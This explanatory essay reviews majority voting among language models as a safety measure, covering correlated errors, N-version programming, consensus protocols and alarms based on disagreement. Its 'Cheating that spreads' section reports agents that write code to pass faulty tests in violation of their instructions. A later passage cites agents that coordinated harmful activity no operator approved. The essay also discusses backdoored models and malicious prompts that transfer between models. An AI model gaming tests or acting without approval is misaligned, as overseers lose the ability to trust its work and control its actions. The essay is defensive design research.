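Four models are necessary only if there is no trusted program to count the votes. A company that runs all the models itself can usually provide one, because such a program is short and much easier to check than a language model. Three models are then enough, because a model that sends its answer only to the vote counter can't send different answers to different participants.

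A fourth model can even make it more likely that two or more fail, which is more than the design tolerates. If each model is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, all four are right 0.95⁴ of the time, or 81.5%, and exactly one is wrong 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³ of the time, or 17.1%. In the remaining 1.4% of cases, two or more are wrong. With three models, this happens only 0.7% of the time, because there are fewer pairs that can fail together. However, two wrong models can't form a majority against two right ones, so four models may reach no decision where three would reach a wrong one.

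A shared cause, such as a myth that every model learned from the same websites, could also make them all fail at once. If the chance of this is 2%, the chance that two or more of four models fail becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.014, or 3.4%.

| Models | Faults tolerated | Chance of more faults, if independent | With a 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, with a trusted voter | 1 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% | 3.4% |
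| 7 | 2 | 0.4% | 2.4% |

A single model would be wrong 6.9% of the time under the same assumptions, so voting still helps. But adding more models can never bring the error rate below 2%.

### Comparing answers in different words

Voting also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for a multiple-choice question but not for a summary, since two good summaries may share few sentences. deVadoss and Artzt suggest having the models vote on something simpler, such as a category or a command like "brake". This works when the system needs a decision, but it does not check the text itself.

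Another option is to have some models write answers and others grade them, as *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes. The paper's tests include dishonest graders that give 100 points to every faulty answer and 0 to every honest one.

An honest grader can also grade poorly if it makes the same mistakes as the models it grades. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers as the answer key for others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, which got no credit for correctly answering questions the grader had got wrong.

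### Programs that fail on the same input

Long before language models existed, engineers asked whether separately written programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting each other, and a voter compares the programs' results as they run.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version passed 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. The versions were very reliable, and six never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions should have failed on the same input about 126 times. They did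 so 1,255 times, and on two inputs, eight versions failed together.

Some of the students made similar mistakes. For example, the program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. Because of this mistake, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are simply harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

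Some supporters of N-version programming disputed these findings, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. The 23 models wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of them passed the initial tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected.

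The most common mistake was in calculating the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), that circle has a radius of 4.25, while a circle with a radius of 2 can contain them. Programs written by different models in different languages contained this mistake.

Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and found that voting still cut the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs failed about 173 times on average. About two thirds of the groups never failed. The others failed on about 416 inputs on average, close to the maximum of 419, which suggests that most of them failed because two members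 had the same bug.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and 12 models. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That gain was 44% of what they would expect if the programs failed independently, and 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed values, where voting would be most useful.

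Tests can reveal shared failures but can't easily rule them out. Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when a system must be extremely reliable, no experiment can justify assuming that its programs fail independently. To be 95% confident that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs, engineers would need about three billion runs without a joint failure.

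### How often do language models make the same mistake?

Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Replacing weak models with better ones may therefore make the remaining errors more alike.

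Some of this agreement probably occurs because certain wrong options are more plausible than others, but a shared mistake can win a vote whatever its cause.

Correlation reduces the value of each additional opinion. A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that N models whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

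independent models when we average their answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Those three forecasts are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, so three people are worth about two.

There is a similar limit for votes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. They treat each model's judgement as a mixture of a part that all the models share and a part of its own. If each model is right with probability p, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

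Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

as the number of models grows. Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and ρ is the correlation between the models' underlying judgements. Li and Hai measured a ρ of about 0.6 between models from different families. For models that are right 95% of the time, this gives a limit of about 1.7%, so even an endless supply of them would remove only about two thirds of the errors. Asking one model several times helped even less, because the typical correlation between its answers was close to 1.

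A vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best model got 90.5% right. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a wrong answer often got more votes.

### Inputs that fool several models

These measurements used ordinary questions, but an attacker can search for an input that fools most of the models. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the vote stays correct if more than half of the models keep the correct verdict however the attacker alters the input. With three models, the attacker must therefore fool at least two.

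Fooling two models may not take twice as much work as fooling one, because a malicious prompt developed on one model sometimes works on others. An attacker could test prompts on a public model and then try the successful ones on the whole group. Models that rarely make the same errors on ordinary questions may still be fooled by the same prompt.

Groups of similar agents (models that can use tools and act on their own) can also fail together outside the laboratory. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hundreds of agents coordinated harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused to take part.

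### Can models agree without a vote counter?

Language models have also been unreliable at reaching agreement by themselves. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Any number that an agent had started with was acceptable. In each round, the agents saw each other's proposals and reasons, then voted on whether to stop.

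None of the agents in the first 600 games was malicious, yet only 41.6% of the games ended in a valid agreement. Most of the others ran out of time. The larger of the two models succeeded in 67% of its games, compared with 16% for the smaller one. Its success rate fell from 75% to 59% when the instructions mentioned that malicious agents might be present. Adding actual malicious agents reduced it further, mainly by preventing agreement rather than by leading the group to a wrong number.

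*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) found that a classical algorithm can help. The experiments used 15 honest agents and a varying number of malicious ones. With two malicious agents, the honest ones agreed in zero to eight out of ten games, depending on how random the model's choices were. In theory, a suitable algorithm could have tolerated seven malicious agents.

They then added a filter that removes the highest and lowest proposals before the agents see them. If the proposals are 20, 21, 21, 22 and 50, and one agent may be malicious, the filter removes 20 and 50. With the filter, the honest agents agreed in all ten games at every setting with two malicious agents. However, the malicious agents had instructions to propose extreme numbers, which the filter removes. A cleverer attacker could propose numbers within the normal range.

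Both studies used small models, so the best current models may reach agreement more often. But the filter worked, which suggests having ordinary software run the protocol and asking the models only for their answers.

Even a perfect protocol guarantees only agreement. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which several models review a request to give a program write access to a system that it should only be able to read. Each model examines the same evidence and casts one signed vote, so none is faulty by the protocol's standards. Yet enough of them vote for the request to approve it, although it breaks a security rule.

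He and Yu therefore add a second number, e, to the usual f, where e is the largest number of honest voters likely to approve the same wrong proposal. A wrong proposal can then collect up to f + e votes, so approval should require at least f + e + 1. With seven voters, f = 1 and e = 3, approval requires five votes, so three voters can block a good proposal by wrongly rejecting it or failing to answer. Designers usually choose f in advance, but they have to estimate e by measuring how often the models make the same mistake.

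### Cheating that spreads

Models in a group can also become more alike by reading each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the test, or cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

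When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted, and 4% cheated when it contained only honest work, compared with 94% when it contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Other models were less easily influenced, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see an accepted cheat.

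Cheating spread even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that saw the cheats in the record, 59 went on to cheat. They may have learned the method from the record even though it was marked as wrong. This suggests that a detector in such a system should hide rejected answers as well as flag them.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% after one round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. On a second problem, no agent in the networks cheated, so the habit didn't always carry over. All the experiments used programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first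 cheat in most of them, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

These results are a reason to keep voting models apart until each has answered. deVadoss and Artzt also recommend isolating them, but they include an option where one model proposes an answer for the others to approve, which would expose every voter to the proposer's mistake if it made one. Each model could instead commit to its answer before seeing any others, as the verifiers in VeriLLM do with their hashes.

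### Using disagreement as an alarm

A vote is more useful when the models fail differently. Tieman and Markou estimate how similar two models are by compressing their answers to everyday prompts, together and separately. Compressing them together saves more space when the answers share many patterns. From 38 models, they selected the groups of five that differed most by this measure. These groups gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. When four of the five models had to agree, the selected groups answered fewer questions, but their answers were no more accurate than those of the other groups.

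Diversity should help more when only one model has the fault. If someone has altered one model's weights, or its supplier has added a backdoor, models from other suppliers are unlikely to respond in the same way, so they can serve as a reference even when no clean copy of the suspicious model exists. This fails if the models are fine-tuned versions of the same backdoored model, or if all were trained on the same poisoned data.

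Disagreement can be a useful warning even when the majority can't be trusted. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that responded to disagreement between two programs without having to decide which was right. In the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their results differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected, and the crew could land safely using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and switched the signals to red if the programs disagreed.

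In the earlier example, with 5% independent errors and a 2% common cause, two models are both wrong about 2.2% of the time. If the system accepts an answer only when they agree, it accepts a wrong answer at most that often. The four-model design has too many faults in 3.4% of cases and needs twice as many models. But the two models also disagree in about 9% of cases, and the system needs a safe fallback for those.

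In the test on Colombian law, all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions. An alarm for any disagreement would therefore have caught nearly all the wrong answers that won the vote. It would also have gone off whenever the weakest model alone was wrong, which might be too often to be useful.

The number of votes to require depends on which mistake does more harm. Li and Hai varied the penalty for approving something bad relative to the penalty for rejecting something good. Compared with a simple majority, choosing the threshold to suit these penalties reduced the total penalty by about 13%, and also accounting for the correlations brought the reduction to about 16%. A single objection might be enough to call in a person for an irreversible payment, while the system could follow the majority for a film recommendation.
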